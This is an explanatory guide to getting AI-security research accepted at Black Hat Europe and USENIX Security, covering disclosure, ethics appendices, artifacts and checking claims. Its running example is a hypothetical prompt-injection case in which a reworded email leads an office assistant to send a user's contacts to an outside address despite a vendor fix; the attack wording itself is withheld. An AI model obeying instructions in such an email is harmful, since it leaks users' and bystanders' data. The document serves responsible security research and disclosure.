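### What Black Hat Europe asks

For its London conference in December 2026, Black Hat asks applicants what real-world problem their research addresses and how it builds on or departs from earlier work. The first answer lets the board judge whether the audience is likely to have that problem. The second also helps the board see whether the applicants know the field, since people who present an ordinary prompt injection as new probably haven't read much about the subject.

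If part of the work is already public, applicants must link to it and estimate what percentage of the material is new. They must also list everywhere else they plan to publish before the conference, including blogs and social media, and say how much they expect to reveal. The board can then judge how much of the talk will be new to the audience. A researcher who plans to warn users in October and keep the method for December should list the October warning.

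Applicants with a new vulnerability must describe it and the systems it affects. They must also state the dates they told the vendor, the current status and whether a patch is available, so the review board can estimate whether the talk would put users at risk. Black Hat "strongly supports coordinated disclosure" but doesn't require it for acceptance. It does want technical details, which an embargo may prevent the researcher from sharing with the board. The researcher should ask the vendor before submitting them, or describe only the effect and the class of flaw and explain why the details are missing.

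Applicants who plan a demonstration must say what they will show the audience to prove their findings. The board can then check whether the evidence matches the claim. A demonstration of an assistant summarizing a malicious email, for example, wouldn't support a claim that the assistant sends files to strangers.

Black Hat also asks whether the applicant's employer sells anything related to the topic and how the applicant will stay neutral. Many speakers work for security companies, so answering yes is unlikely to disqualify an applicant. The answer helps the board judge whether the talk would be useful to people who don't buy the employer's products. Black Hat refused product pitches in an early call for papers, and its later terms allowed speakers to show their employer's logo on only two slides.

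A full paper is optional, and the proposal has to make sense without one. Applicants may link to a whitepaper or slides, but the links must open without a login. These links should not lead to the working text of an unfixed attack.

Black Hat's submission form has no separate field for how often an attack works or what happens without the attack. Applicants can put both figures in the outline, where Black Hat asks for findings and results.

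### Changes since 2024

Black Hat required less of applicants two years earlier. In its *Call for Papers* (2024), for its Singapore conference in April 2025, applicants could leave the problem field blank. They had to list other conferences but not planned blog posts. If their employer offered a solution to the issue in the talk, they had to describe it and explain how they would stay neutral. A company whose email filters couldn't stop a particular attack could truthfully have answered no to the question about its products in 2024, but would have to answer yes in 2026. By spring 2025, Black Hat was requesting the percentage of new material in its *SecTor 2025 CFP Preparation Doc* (2025), the form for its Toronto conference.

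The rule on generated text has also become stricter. In 2024, Black Hat prohibited submissions with text "generated entirely" by a language model and allowed models only to edit or polish the author's own words. Applicants had to say whether and how they had used one. The old wording still applied to the 2026 Las Vegas conference, whose call closed in March, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Blackhat and Human Factors* (2026). The London form, which opened in June, bars generated text from every part of the submission. Applicants may still use a model to edit what they have written or to help review earlier work, and they no longer have to declare it.

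Black Hat doesn't give a reason for the ban, but an obvious one is that its board judges research mainly from a written description, and a model can write a fluent account of tests that nobody ran. Dropping the declaration makes the rule depend more on applicants' honesty, although board members can still ask questions that only someone who did the work could answer.

### An AI-track reviewer's complaints

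Hamiel (2023), in *Black Hat AI Track Submissions*, described the proposals he had read as a member of the review board. Excitement about language models had brought in many newcomers that year, which he welcomed, but many of them said they used "AI" for a task without naming the method. Others added a language model to a problem that already had a good solution.

Hamiel was most surprised by how many applicants gave no way to tell whether their approach had worked. He wanted to know how well it performed and how it compared with more traditional methods. Without those figures, he assumed the applicants had only tried to make something run and had ignored how effective it was. He accepted that a failed experiment could, in some circumstances, make a good talk if other people could learn from it.

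Many proposals also lacked the detail attendees would need to reproduce the work. Hamiel advised people who couldn't share enough because of confidentiality or intellectual property to reconsider applying, since their talk would look more like a sales pitch. This is harsh on researchers who have found a flaw that isn't fixed yet, because they have a good reason to withhold the working example. They can still explain how they set up the tests and how attendees can run similar ones on their own systems. Hamiel also says attendees can use an approach without getting a tool or code.

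He gave no counts, so we can't tell from his account how common each fault was. Later comments from board members are about other subjects. Shostack, who runs the human factors track, wrote in 2026 that the board had widened the track's description the year before to invite new ideas about using generative AI to manipulate people. The track still excludes simple uses of voice cloning or deepfake video. The board had also added a track called "Unsure" for people who don't know where their work belongs, and track leaders sort those proposals themselves. That should help with another of Hamiel's complaints, that many people chose the AI track for talks about something else. It is harder to tell from outside whether applicants now report results more carefully.

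### Rewriting a weak proposal

Suppose the researchers who studied the imaginary office assistant published their whitepaper in June and then tested the vendor's fix. They found that a reworded email still makes the assistant send a user's contacts to a stranger. They reported this to the vendor on 6 July, so their 90 days end on 4 October. They want to speak in London in December, and their first abstract reads:

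"AI is transforming the workplace, but is it safe? Using a groundbreaking technique, we completely compromised a leading AI assistant with a single email. Could your company be next? Join us for a live hack you won't forget!"

The board can't tell from this what the attack does, how often it works or what is new since June. Hamiel specifically advises against asking the reviewers questions, because they need answers to evaluate the work. At 38 words, the abstract is also about half the minimum length of 75. A better version would be:

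"An office assistant that can read and send email may obey instructions in a stranger's message. We reported such a flaw in one assistant in March 2026, and the vendor released a fix in April. We then wrote 12 new versions of the email to get around the fix and tested the most effective one again in 100 new sessions. In 31 of them, the assistant sent a test account's contacts to an outside address. When we allowed it to write only to saved contacts, it sent nothing to outsiders in 100 sessions. We will explain why the fix failed, how to change this setting, and how to test an assistant safely. We will withhold the email's wording until the vendor has fixed the flaw."

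Their other answers need similar work:

| Question | Weak answer | Reviewable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI is the biggest threat facing companies today | Customers who installed the April fix may believe that their contacts are safe |
| New material | 100 percent | About 70 percent. The June whitepaper, linked here, covers only the original flaw |
| Disclosure status | Yes | Reported on 6 July; the vendor has confirmed the flaw; no patch yet; our deadline is 4 October |
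| Demonstration | A live hack | A recorded attack on a test account and, if there is a new fix, a live attempt against it |
| Employer's products | No | Our employer sells email filters. We will recommend a free setting in the assistant and will not discuss the filters |
| Permission to publish at once | Yes | No, because the abstract reveals that the fix can fail |

The revised proposal still has weak points. The researchers tested only one product, so a board member could reasonably ask why people who use another assistant should attend. They could answer by testing a second assistant or by showing that the test is easy to adapt. The board also can't verify the 31 successes from the abstract alone, so the researchers should keep the session records ready and offer a video with the email's wording hidden.

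Some reviewers now use AI tools too. In *reviewing ai generated submissions with ai*, conference reviewer cryptax (2026) describes downloading submissions with a script and passing them to an AI agent, and adds that free models will work. If such a model runs on another company's server, that company receives any details of an unfixed flaw, which is another reason to leave the wording of an attack out of a proposal.

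### What "peer-reviewed" means at Black Hat

Black Hat's advice to applicants says that board members score the proposals, debate them on calls and then make the final choices. They send any questions to the applicant through the submission system.

Black Hat's *SecTor Briefings* (2025) says that the board checks each proposal for uniqueness, expertise and accuracy, and often asks about bold claims. It says the best proposals come with academic-grade papers, proof-of-concept code or video, and that proposals with a whitepaper get priority. A board member could run the code, but Black Hat doesn't promise that anyone will, and it accepts proposals without code or a paper, so the accuracy check is mostly an expert judgment about whether the claims are plausible.

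Black Hat's *Regional Review Board* for Europe lists Ali Abbasi, who leads a research group on the security of embedded systems (small computers inside other machines). A specialist like him could quickly spot an old attack under a new name, but would have much more trouble spotting an invented success rate in a well-written proposal. After selection, a board member may also review the draft slides or a speaker may have to rehearse, according to Black Hat's *Call for Papers* from an earlier year. Black Hat describes this as help with presenting and doesn't require it of everyone.

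Shostack writes that academic committees often don't count a Black Hat talk as a publication, so researchers can speak there and publish the paper later. He advises researchers who plan to do both to check with the other venue and to tell Black Hat.

#### Independence and sponsors

Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, says in SiliconANGLE's *How peer review keeps Black Hat's global stage credible* (2026) that a board separate from the organizers reviews every paper for authenticity and relevance, and that nothing reaches the Black Hat stage without this review. SiliconANGLE's interview studio was a paid media partner of the event, so the article is best read as Black Hat's own account.

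Her claim applies to the 100 or more Briefings that Black Hat announced for Las Vegas in 2026, but not to the 120 or more sponsored sessions. A company can present good research in a session it paid for, but it can't cite the review board as evidence of the research's quality.

Some companies both sponsor Black Hat and present research there. Zenity, for example, was a commercial partner in the year it presented its study of AI browsers. Black Hat's *Call for Papers* says that sponsorship has never influenced the choice of Briefings. The overlap doesn't prove otherwise, since companies that study a subject also tend to advertise to people interested in it.

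The board is separate from the organizers, but its members can also be speakers. Shostack mentions on Shostack + Friends Blog (2026) that he had a talk on the 2026 program about the ways language models can go wrong. Board members are often active researchers, so the audience would miss some good talks if they were all excluded. Black Hat could reassure readers by publishing how the board handles a member's own proposal.

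Pallett says Black Hat received thousands of submissions in 2026. If at least 2,000 of them were for Las Vegas, the board accepted at most about one in 20. A rate that low means speakers faced stiff competition, but the board could have reached it without testing the proposals it accepted.

### How other conferences choose

Black Hat asks for speakers' names, experience and a video of an earlier talk, which helps it avoid poor speakers but may favor familiar ones. [un]prompted is fairer to unknown researchers. Under its *Call for Speakers*, reviewers' blind scores determine the ranking, and a speaker's record only breaks ties. DEF CON's villages and communities run their own selections. One of them, AppSec Village, which covers application security, promises in its *Call for Proposals* (2026) that reviewers will never see an applicant's name.

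BSidesLV's *Call for Papers* (2026) advises applicants to list their solutions so the committee can evaluate them, rather than promise to reveal "several novel solutions" on the day. This advice is useful for applicants to any conference. BSidesLV also pairs first-time speakers with experienced mentors for four months.

AI Village (2026), a group of hackers and data scientists, invited posters on attacks against AI agents for DEF CON. It welcomed failed attempts and reproductions of published attacks, which rarely make exciting talks but help readers judge earlier claims. MEACS is a DEF CON community for security researchers with roots in the Middle East and Africa. Its *Call for Speakers* (2026) has the strictest disclosure rules in this group of sources.

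| Event | Who selects | What they favor | Must the vendor know first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hat Europe | Review board that sees names | New research that practitioners can use | Encouraged, and applicants must give the status |
| BSidesLV | Committee | Specific solutions and a detailed outline | No stated condition |
| [un]prompted | Reviewers who at first see no names | Technical depth and evidence | No stated condition |
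| AI Village posters | Program committee | Work on attacking and defending agents, including failures | Yes, unless the target is authorized or has a public bug bounty |
| AppSec Village | Reviewers who never see names | Relevance and an engaging session | No stated condition |
| MEACS | Community organizers | Original technical work and a clear outline | Yes, and reviewers check |

A conference that states no disclosure condition may still reject a talk that would expose users, and researchers have the same duties at any venue. DEF CON's practice also leaves room for judgment. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* says that researchers gave advance notice "when appropriate" to someone who could fix the listed vulnerabilities.

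MEACS goes further and tells applicants not to submit material under an embargo or non-disclosure agreement that they can't clear before the event. This protects the organizers from a last-minute cancellation, but it also lets a vendor keep a talk off the program by refusing to end an embargo. AI Village avoids this by requiring disclosure to the vendor but not the vendor's consent or a finished patch.

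Organizers also differ on how much of an earlier talk a team may reuse. Wall of Sheep, which runs talks at DEF CON, accepts a talk given elsewhere if at least 20 percent is new. Summercon, a New York conference, prefers entirely new talks and asks speakers to include setbacks and dead ends (*CFP Open 2026*, 2026). A talk that includes them can be more informative than a polished success, because listeners learn which attacks failed.

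### Demonstrations

A live demonstration convinces an audience that an attack works on the current product, but it is unreliable because an AI agent's behavior varies between sessions. An attack that succeeds in 31 percent of sessions has a 69 percent chance of failing on the first attempt. Ten attempts give the speaker about a 98 percent chance of at least one success, but they may take most of a 30-minute talk. The vendor may also change the model on the morning of the talk.

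A recorded demo avoids the problems of a live one but is easy to edit, so the speaker should leave one full attempt uncut and show the product version, the date, and the total number of attempts and successes on screen. If the vendor has fixed the flaw, the speaker can play a recording from before the fix and then try the same attack live on the new version. If the attack still works, the speaker should stop and report it to the vendor after the talk.

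Either kind of demonstration should use the researchers' own accounts, filled with invented data. Speakers should never attack an audience member's device or account, even as a joke. AI Village, for example, excludes work that requires targeting real users or outside services without permission.

Real information can still get into a demonstration by accident, through an email notification, an open browser tab or a customer's name in a log. A speaker can prevent most of this by using a new user account and a browser profile made for the talk. They should also check the recording frame by frame and cover anything private with a solid block rather than a blur, because software can sometimes recover blurred text. If the flaw is unfixed, they should also cover the attack's wording, since anyone in the room can photograph the screen.

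### When the patch is late or the vendor objects

Speakers should prepare two sets of slides if the patch might be late. One includes the attack method, and the other covers only the effect, the conditions an attacker needs and the steps users can take. About two weeks before the talk, speakers can ask the vendor for a written update and choose which set to use. This leaves time to tell the organizers and rehearse the shorter version. A talk without the method can still be useful if it teaches people to test and restrict their own agents.

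If the vendor promises a patch a few days after the conference, the speaker can usually give the shorter talk and publish the method later. If the vendor has missed its deadline by months and offers no date, the speaker has more reason to name the product, but the working text may still be too dangerous to show. Speakers at an event with rules like MEACS's may have to withdraw if the embargo is still in force.

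A vendor that objects to a talk may have found a mistake. The researcher should ask which statement is wrong, or which detail would help an attacker, and correct or remove it if the vendor is right. A complaint that the talk will embarrass the company is not a reason to change it. However, the researcher may have to change the talk to comply with an agreement they signed, such as a bug bounty's confidentiality rules.

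Researchers should get their employer's written approval before they apply, so that they are less likely to have to choose between their job and their talk, as Michael Lynn did. Black Hat refers SecTor speakers with legal questions to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that offers them free consultations. Speakers shouldn't count on the conference to hold their slot. Black Hat maintained in 2005 that the slot belonged to Lynn, but its 2025 terms for SecTor let it withdraw an accepted talk without giving a reason.

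#### Publishing the slides

Black Hat put slides from its April 2026 Singapore conference online by 8:00 the morning after each day's talks, according to its *Slides & CPEs* (2026). It published only the slides that speakers provided, so a speaker waiting for a patch could hold theirs back. Before the talk begins, a speaker should make sure the slides are safe to publish, because there is little time to change them overnight.

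Speakers at [un]prompted have to be ready much sooner. They submit their presentation four weeks in advance, so a talk on 27 October is due on 29 September, and they give a trial run to members of the selection committee. The committee can catch mistakes in time to fix them, and it sees much more of the finished work than a board that reads only a proposal. But its members also learn about any flaw the talk reveals up to a month before the public does. If the flaw is still under embargo, the researcher should get the vendor's agreement to share it with the committee, or send slides without the method and add it once the patch is out.

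## Getting a paper through academic ethics and artifact review

An academic program committee reads the finished paper before deciding whether to accept it. At USENIX Security, the committee also expects the code and data behind the paper. Authors can respond to the reviewers before the decision.

Suppose the researchers who got around the office assistant's April fix want to publish at USENIX Security in Denver in August 2027. The conference has two submission rounds, and they aim for the second. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) gives these dates:

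| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 January | Authors register the title, author list, topics and a draft abstract |
| 26 January | The paper is due |
| 29 January | Artifacts (code, data and other material needed to check the results) are due |
| 9 March | USENIX announces early rejections |
| 8 to 15 April | Authors answer the reviews in a rebuttal |
| 6 May | USENIX announces its decisions |
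| 18 May | Deadline for a shepherd to approve requested changes |
| 3 June | The final paper is due |
| 11 August | The conference opens and USENIX publishes the paper |

The chairs can reject a paper without review (a desk rejection) if it is out of scope or cites references that don't exist. USENIX has named the open-source tool it will use to look for invented references, so authors can run it themselves. For 2026, USENIX also threatened to desk-reject papers containing prompt injections meant to disrupt the review.

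Authors whose papers are rejected early find out six weeks after submission instead of waiting until May. The others can use the rebuttal to correct misunderstandings. For example, if a reviewer asks whether the assistant ever leaks contacts without an attack, the researchers can point to their baseline.

In May the committee accepts the paper, rejects it or accepts it on condition that the researchers make some changes. A shepherd, usually one of the reviewers, must approve these changes, which are typically clarifications or a fuller account of the paper's limits. USENIX stopped offering major revisions in 2026, and 12 days is too short for most new experiments. Researchers who expect reviewers to ask for tests of a second assistant should run those tests before January.

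### What reviewers can check

A USENIX reviewer gets up to 13 pages of main text and, in most cases, the artifacts, while Black Hat's board usually has only a short proposal. With the records of all 100 sessions, a USENIX reviewer can verify the count of 31 successful attacks and check whether the authors left out any failures, but can't easily detect carefully faked records.

Unlike Black Hat's board, USENIX reviewers don't see the authors' names or employers, so the researchers must remove identifying details from their session records and cite their June whitepaper as if someone else had written it. A reviewer who heard their London talk will probably recognize the work anyway. USENIX accepts this risk and lets authors give talks, post preprints and report flaws during review, as long as they don't time publicity to reveal who they are.

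Reviewers don't have to read optional appendices, so the number of attempts and the baseline belong in the main text.

Authors who work on the security of machine learning must also show that their paper matters to people who secure whole systems. USENIX lists prompt injections and jailbreaks among the suitable topics. Its 2026 instructions require a threat model that covers four points, which the researchers could answer as follows:

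- **Attacker:** a stranger who knows the user's email address
- **Threat surface:** the inbox the assistant reads and the tool it uses to send mail
- **Generality:** one assistant tested, so the result may not apply to others
- **Practicality:** 31 successes in 100 sessions with default settings, and none when the assistant could write only to saved contacts

A study of how well a model handles random noise would be out of scope because nobody is attacking the model. A paper that uses machine learning to detect phishing websites belongs under web security.

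A paper that reports a serious flaw may still be rejected. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, mohannadcse, a reviewer for the academic conference IEEE S&P, warns that a striking finding can read like a technical report if it lacks a scientific framework. The committee accepted one paper with this weakness because the flaws it reported were so serious, but mohannadcse advises authors not to count on such an exception. The researchers would do better to explain why the April fix failed and what that implies for similar fixes.

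### The Linux patches and the first ethics committees

In 2021 IEEE S&P accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately sent flawed code changes to the maintainers of the Linux kernel. The researchers were testing whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into an open-source project this way. The maintainers, who had not agreed to take part, objected, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

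Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, write that the researchers who ran the study had not realized they were experimenting on people. During peer review, the researchers consulted their institutional review board (IRB), the university body that approves research on human subjects. This usual safeguard failed because the board decided that the study had no human subjects. A test of an AI agent can raise the same problem. A researcher who emails a company's help desk to see whether its agent leaks data may also take up the time of the staff who read those emails.

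IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026). Hantke and colleagues asked 20 security researchers why ethics had become so important to conferences, and nine mentioned the Linux paper, more than any other paper. One senior researcher called it only "a catalyst" and pointed to rising ethical awareness across society. Conferences had also grown too large for a whole committee to meet and discuss every paper. USENIX had first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, so the dispute over the Linux paper probably sped up a change that was already under way.

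An ethics committee usually sees only the papers that reviewers have flagged. One or two members read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. Of the other two leading academic conferences, NDSS now also has an ethics committee, while CCS leaves ethics review to its subject-track chairs. Reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may miss ethical problems, so one of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers.

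### What authors wrote when ethics sections were optional

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers they collected from these four conferences for 2024, when none of the four required authors to discuss ethics. They found no such discussion in 839 papers, or 73 percent. Another 270 had a dedicated ethics section, and 45 covered ethics elsewhere in the text.

Many of the papers that didn't discuss ethics contained proofs or new system designs and reported no specific flaw, so their authors may have had little to discuss. Of the 116 papers on research involving people, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about one in five of the rest.

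Vulnerability disclosure came up in 257 papers, but only 159 included any effort to weigh or reduce the research's risks. Telling the vendor is important, but the test may still have affected others, and publication may still help attackers.

The count has some weaknesses. Two people independently coded each of the first 460 papers, but only one person coded each later paper, and the lead author spot-checked a tenth of the total. Hantke and colleagues searched the same conferences' 2024 papers for ethics vocabulary and found it in 22 percent, compared with the 27 percent that Sri Ramulu and colleagues found by reading. By both counts, most papers didn't discuss ethics. Neither count covers ethical issues that authors considered but left out, or studies that researchers abandoned or conferences rejected.

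Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 researchers. Most found ethics hard to define, and many described it as weighing harm against benefit. One thought it could be unethical to refuse to do a little harm for a lot of good. The Minnesota researchers could have defended their Linux experiment in the same way. A peer reviewer who reasons like this and one who puts consent first might therefore reach opposite decisions about the same paper. The team recruited interviewees through professional contacts, and people who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each view is.

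### USENIX's rules for 2025, 2026 and 2027

USENIX has changed its rules on ethics sections for each of its last three editions:

| Edition | Ethics section | Expected content |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Required | A discussion of ethics, with guidelines that authors could depart from |
| 2026 | Required, as a separate appendix | An analysis of everyone the research might affect, or a reason for using another approach |
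| 2027 | Strongly encouraged | A discussion of ethical considerations and implications |

The 2025 requirement surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20 percent of papers in the first round were rejected, mostly for lacking an ethics section. USENIX's wording may have contributed, because its August 2024 summary of changes gave authors an extra page "to discuss" ethics, while in another version of the summary the discussion was "mandatory".

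For 2026, USENIX required the appendix to be titled "Ethical Considerations" and said that a wrong title could lead to desk rejection. Authors also had to attest that they believed their research and their plans for after publication were ethical.

#### The organizers' reasons

Hantke and colleagues report two arguments for requiring an ethics section. USENIX said it is an applied conference and expects ethics to matter in every submission. One interviewee said the most troubling papers come from authors who don't realize that ethics applies to them. An optional section does little to reach those authors.

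For 2027, USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need only "limited ethical analysis". It wants authors and reviewers to save their effort for research with new or substantial risks, but doesn't explain why it changed its position.

Complaints about the old rule may have contributed to the change. A program chair told Hantke and colleagues that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. USENIX published the new rule after these interviews, but no organizer has confirmed that the complaints influenced it.

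The relaxed rule will spare many authors a pointless page, but it also lets careless ones skip the exercise. USENIX still asks reviewers to judge every paper's ethics, and it can request more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors who attack a product in use should write the appendix anyway, because reviewers will probably have questions and the authors will have only a week in April to answer them.

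#### How far the interviews support a stricter rule

Hantke and colleagues recommend requiring an ethics section in every paper, with clearly defined exceptions. They base this on 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers between April 2025 and January 2026. More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work.

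The interviewees also rated proposals from 1 to 5. Adding outside ethics experts to the committees scored 4.60, a single committee for all four conferences scored 4.00, and a badge for excellent ethics sections scored only 2.45. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one conference and accepted at another, which a shared committee might prevent. But the researchers told the interviewees to ignore feasibility, so proposals that are hard to carry out probably scored higher than they otherwise would have.

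Eleven of the 20 worked in the United States, and all the junior researchers had published at one of the four conferences. The 20 did not include people whose work these conferences had always rejected, perhaps for ethical reasons, and who might have objected.

Ben Stock, one of the study's four authors, was USENIX Security's program co-chair for 2026, so he helped run a conference whose rules the study assesses. The lead author conducted the interviews without the project's principal investigator, which may have helped people speak freely, and the complaints quoted in the study are fairly blunt.

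### A stakeholder analysis for the office assistant

USENIX still recommends its 2026 ethics guidelines to authors for 2027. Authors following them list the stakeholders, meaning everyone the research might affect, including themselves, then consider the effects of doing the research and of publishing it. They describe the harms they reduced and those they could not, and explain why they decided to run the study and why they decided to publish it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) focuses on identifying stakeholders and includes worked examples from its authors' laboratory.

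For the bypass of the April fix, the analysis might begin like this:

| Stakeholder | Testing | Publishing | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Safe if the team uses only its own accounts | They learn about a setting that stops the attack, but those who miss the warning may face more attacks | They keep trusting a fix that doesn't work |
| Vendor | It pays for a few hundred sessions | It may lose customers, but has more reason to repair the flaw | It avoids embarrassment until someone else finds the flaw |
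| Other vendors with the same flaw | No effect unless the team tests their products | They can check their products, but may have no fix ready | They don't learn of the risk |
| Bystanders in users' contact lists | Real contacts would lose privacy; invented ones can't | They may get more scam emails, or fewer if users change the setting | Their details remain at risk without their knowledge |
| Attackers | They gain nothing if the tests stay private | They learn that the fix can fail, and get the wording if the team prints it | Those who already know the attack can keep using it |
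| Research team | It may break the terms of service | It gains recognition but may face a legal threat | It loses a paper and may feel responsible for later attacks |

Bystanders are easy to overlook because they may never have heard of the assistant. They can't change its settings, and a warning to customers won't reach them.

USENIX suggests using the principles of the Menlo Report, a 2012 ethics framework for computing research. The principles are beneficence (weighing harms and benefits), respect for persons, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. These can conflict. If some users offered their real inboxes for the test, the success rate would be more realistic, and the benefits might outweigh the harms. But the volunteers' contacts would not have consented, and respect for persons counts against using their data without consent. The researchers can avoid the conflict by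 using invented contacts and saying in the paper that a real inbox might give a different result.

Their decision to test is then easy to defend, because customers are relying on the fix and the test exposes nobody's data. Publication is harder to justify if the vendor still has no patch. The researchers could write: "Customers who miss our warning will remain exposed. We decided to publish because a free setting stops the attack, and we have withheld the email's wording." Acknowledging a harm they could not remove will be more useful to reviewers than claiming that the work has no risks.

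USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability to the vendor as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if they have not done so before submission, unless they give a convincing reason. The appendix should say whom the researchers told and what happened. If the flaw affects several vendors, USENIX suggests using a coordinator, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

USENIX warns authors not to make a decision first and then look for an ethical argument to support it. It also rejects the common shortcuts of relying on an IRB's approval and pointing to an earlier study that used the same method.

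### Sharing artifacts without releasing the attack

Reviewers want the material they need to reproduce the attack, but anyone who downloads it could use the attack too. *Ethics and open science policy*, a page on the artifact review website secartifacts, says that USENIX will immediately reject a paper if its authors don't share their artifacts publicly, even after conditional acceptance. The page doesn't mention exceptions, but USENIX allows some.

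For 2026, USENIX accepted licensing restrictions, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns as possible reasons to withhold an artifact. Its examples included interview transcripts and exploits for flaws with no fix. Authors had to explain the omission when they submitted the paper and still publish everything harmless. If the reviewers disagreed, the authors had to share the artifact or the paper would not be published.

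Under the 2026 rules, acceptance depended on keeping any artifact supplied at submission publicly available. A team that showed reviewers a working attack could therefore seem to be promising to publish it. USENIX partly addressed this by letting authors store sensitive files in a repository where people must request access.

The 2027 rules are clearer. USENIX asks authors to submit sensitive artifacts for confidential review if they can, and to state which ones they will not make public. Only the assigned committee members may use artifacts submitted this way. Reviewers can then test an attack without the authors having to release it publicly.

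The researchers could divide their material this way:

| Material | Reviewers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Test program and invented contacts | Yes | Yes |
| Counts for all 200 sessions, with and without the stricter setting | Yes | Yes |
| Full session records | Yes | With the email's wording removed |
| The 12 versions of the email | Yes | After the vendor has fixed the flaw |

They should check the program and the records for copies of the email, because a single forgotten log could release the attack.

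CCS has also published papers whose authors withheld sensitive data. Hantke and colleagues released their interview questions, ratings and analysis scripts but kept the transcripts private, because readers might identify program chairs from what they said. Sri Ramulu and colleagues withheld part of their data on the 1,154 papers so that nobody could use it to shame individual authors. Both teams were protecting people's privacy or reputation, so their papers don't show how CCS would treat a working attack.

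#### The check after acceptance

In 2026 a separate committee confirmed that the public files of every accepted paper matched those the reviewers had seen. Authors had to use permanent storage such as Zenodo, because they could delete files from a personal website or GitHub. This check shows that the files exist but not that the results are right.

Authors could also ask the committee to run the artifact and try to reproduce the results, even if they could not make it public. This is especially useful for a withheld attack, because outsiders can confirm that it works without the authors publishing it. For 2027, USENIX no longer invites papers that replicate earlier studies, which makes this optional check more valuable. The check works less well for a product that runs on the vendor's servers. If the vendor updates the model before the committee tries the email and the attack fails, the committee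 can't tell whether the original result was wrong, so the dated session records are important evidence.

### When a preprint comes before ethics review

If the researchers posted a preprint on 26 January, the day the paper is due, it would be public for 72 days before the rebuttal began. An ethics committee might then persuade them to remove the email's wording, or recommend that USENIX reject the paper, but neither step would remove any copies people had already made.

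Conferences have occasionally published a disputed paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. A senior researcher told Hantke and colleagues that preprints of such papers often circulate without the statement, so readers may miss it.

Harm from the research itself comes even earlier. The Linux maintainers had already spent time on the flawed patches by the time IEEE S&P's reviewers saw the paper. Three junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an ethics committee before starting a study, but at least four senior ones thought committees lack the time. Two senior researchers recalled a service for such questions that closed because few people used it. Other proposals would have researchers register their plans in advance or bring them to review boards shared by several institutions.

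Until such a service exists, researchers can draft the stakeholder analysis before the first test and show it to a colleague outside the project. They can write a second draft before posting a preprint, and leave the attack's wording out of any version they post before the fix.

They should also check when the conference will release the paper. USENIX publishes papers from its first round months before the conference, and in 2026 it gave registered attendees early online access to all papers. Authors can request an embargo until the opening day, and for the second round of 2027 they must ask by 1 July. The 2026 instructions let authors embargo the title and abstract as well as the paper, which is useful if the title alone reveals that a vendor's fix has failed.

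## Checking and correcting claims after publication

A conference assigns reviewers to a submission and gives them a deadline. Once a whitepaper or talk is public, anyone can check it but nobody is required to, so a false claim may stand for months until someone with the right knowledge happens to come across it and decides to write about it.

The checks people do make catch different mistakes:

| Check | What it can detect | Where it fails |
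|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the attack | An attack that never worked, or works far less often than the authors claimed | The vendor has changed the product, or the authors withheld the attack |
| Vendor's rebuttal | A wrong version, an unusual setting or a misread log | The vendor has a reason to play down the finding, and outsiders can't see its logs |
| Practitioners' posts | Old work under a new name, and claims that don't match what practitioners see every day | A post may offer nothing but the writer's reputation as evidence |
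| Questions from the press | Conditions missing from the announcement | A reporter in a hurry may just repeat the announcement |
| Later papers | Results that hold for one product but not for others | They take months or years, and may cite the claim without testing it |

### When nobody can rerun the attack

The email in the office assistant whitepaper succeeded in 14 of 20 sessions. Suppose a second team tries it and succeeds in 9 of 20. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so the second result doesn't refute the first. If the second team gets 0 of 20 on the same version with the same settings, the first team probably made a mistake in the test or left out a condition.

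However, the vendor fixed the flaw before the whitepaper came out, so a failed rerun would probably tell readers only about the fix.

If customers install the product themselves, someone can usually find an old copy and test it. If it runs on the vendor's servers, only the vendor can restore the old version, and it may not have kept a copy. A vendor that disputes a result could settle the matter by giving an outside tester temporary access to the old version.

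If readers can't rerun an attack after the flaw is fixed, they have to rely on what people recorded before the fix. The best evidence is a successful rerun by someone with no stake in the result, such as an artifact committee. A vendor's advisory or bounty payment is also good evidence that the flaw existed, since vendors rarely pay for flaws that don't exist, but it doesn't confirm the attack's success rate. Full session records are weaker because the authors made them, and a video of one success is weaker still. Before the fix, authors can ask someone outside the team to rerun the attack under the same embargo, then name that person in the paper.

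Nobody can rerun a criminal's attack. Readers of a claim about real attacks can only examine the records, if the authors have published any.

### The withdrawn ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, claimed that AI was already behind most ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked in the cybersecurity program at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for a vendor, Safe Security.

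The claim in the body of the paper is narrower. The authors attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83 percent, to "threat actors utilizing AI". They applied this label to groups rather than individual attacks, so if a gang once used a chatbot to polish an email, all of its attacks could count toward the 80 percent. The authors didn't say how a group had to use AI to qualify, and their section on the attacks they analyzed doesn't name the source of the records.

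The press repeated the stronger version of the claim. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks, and called the data "comprehensive" and "real-world".

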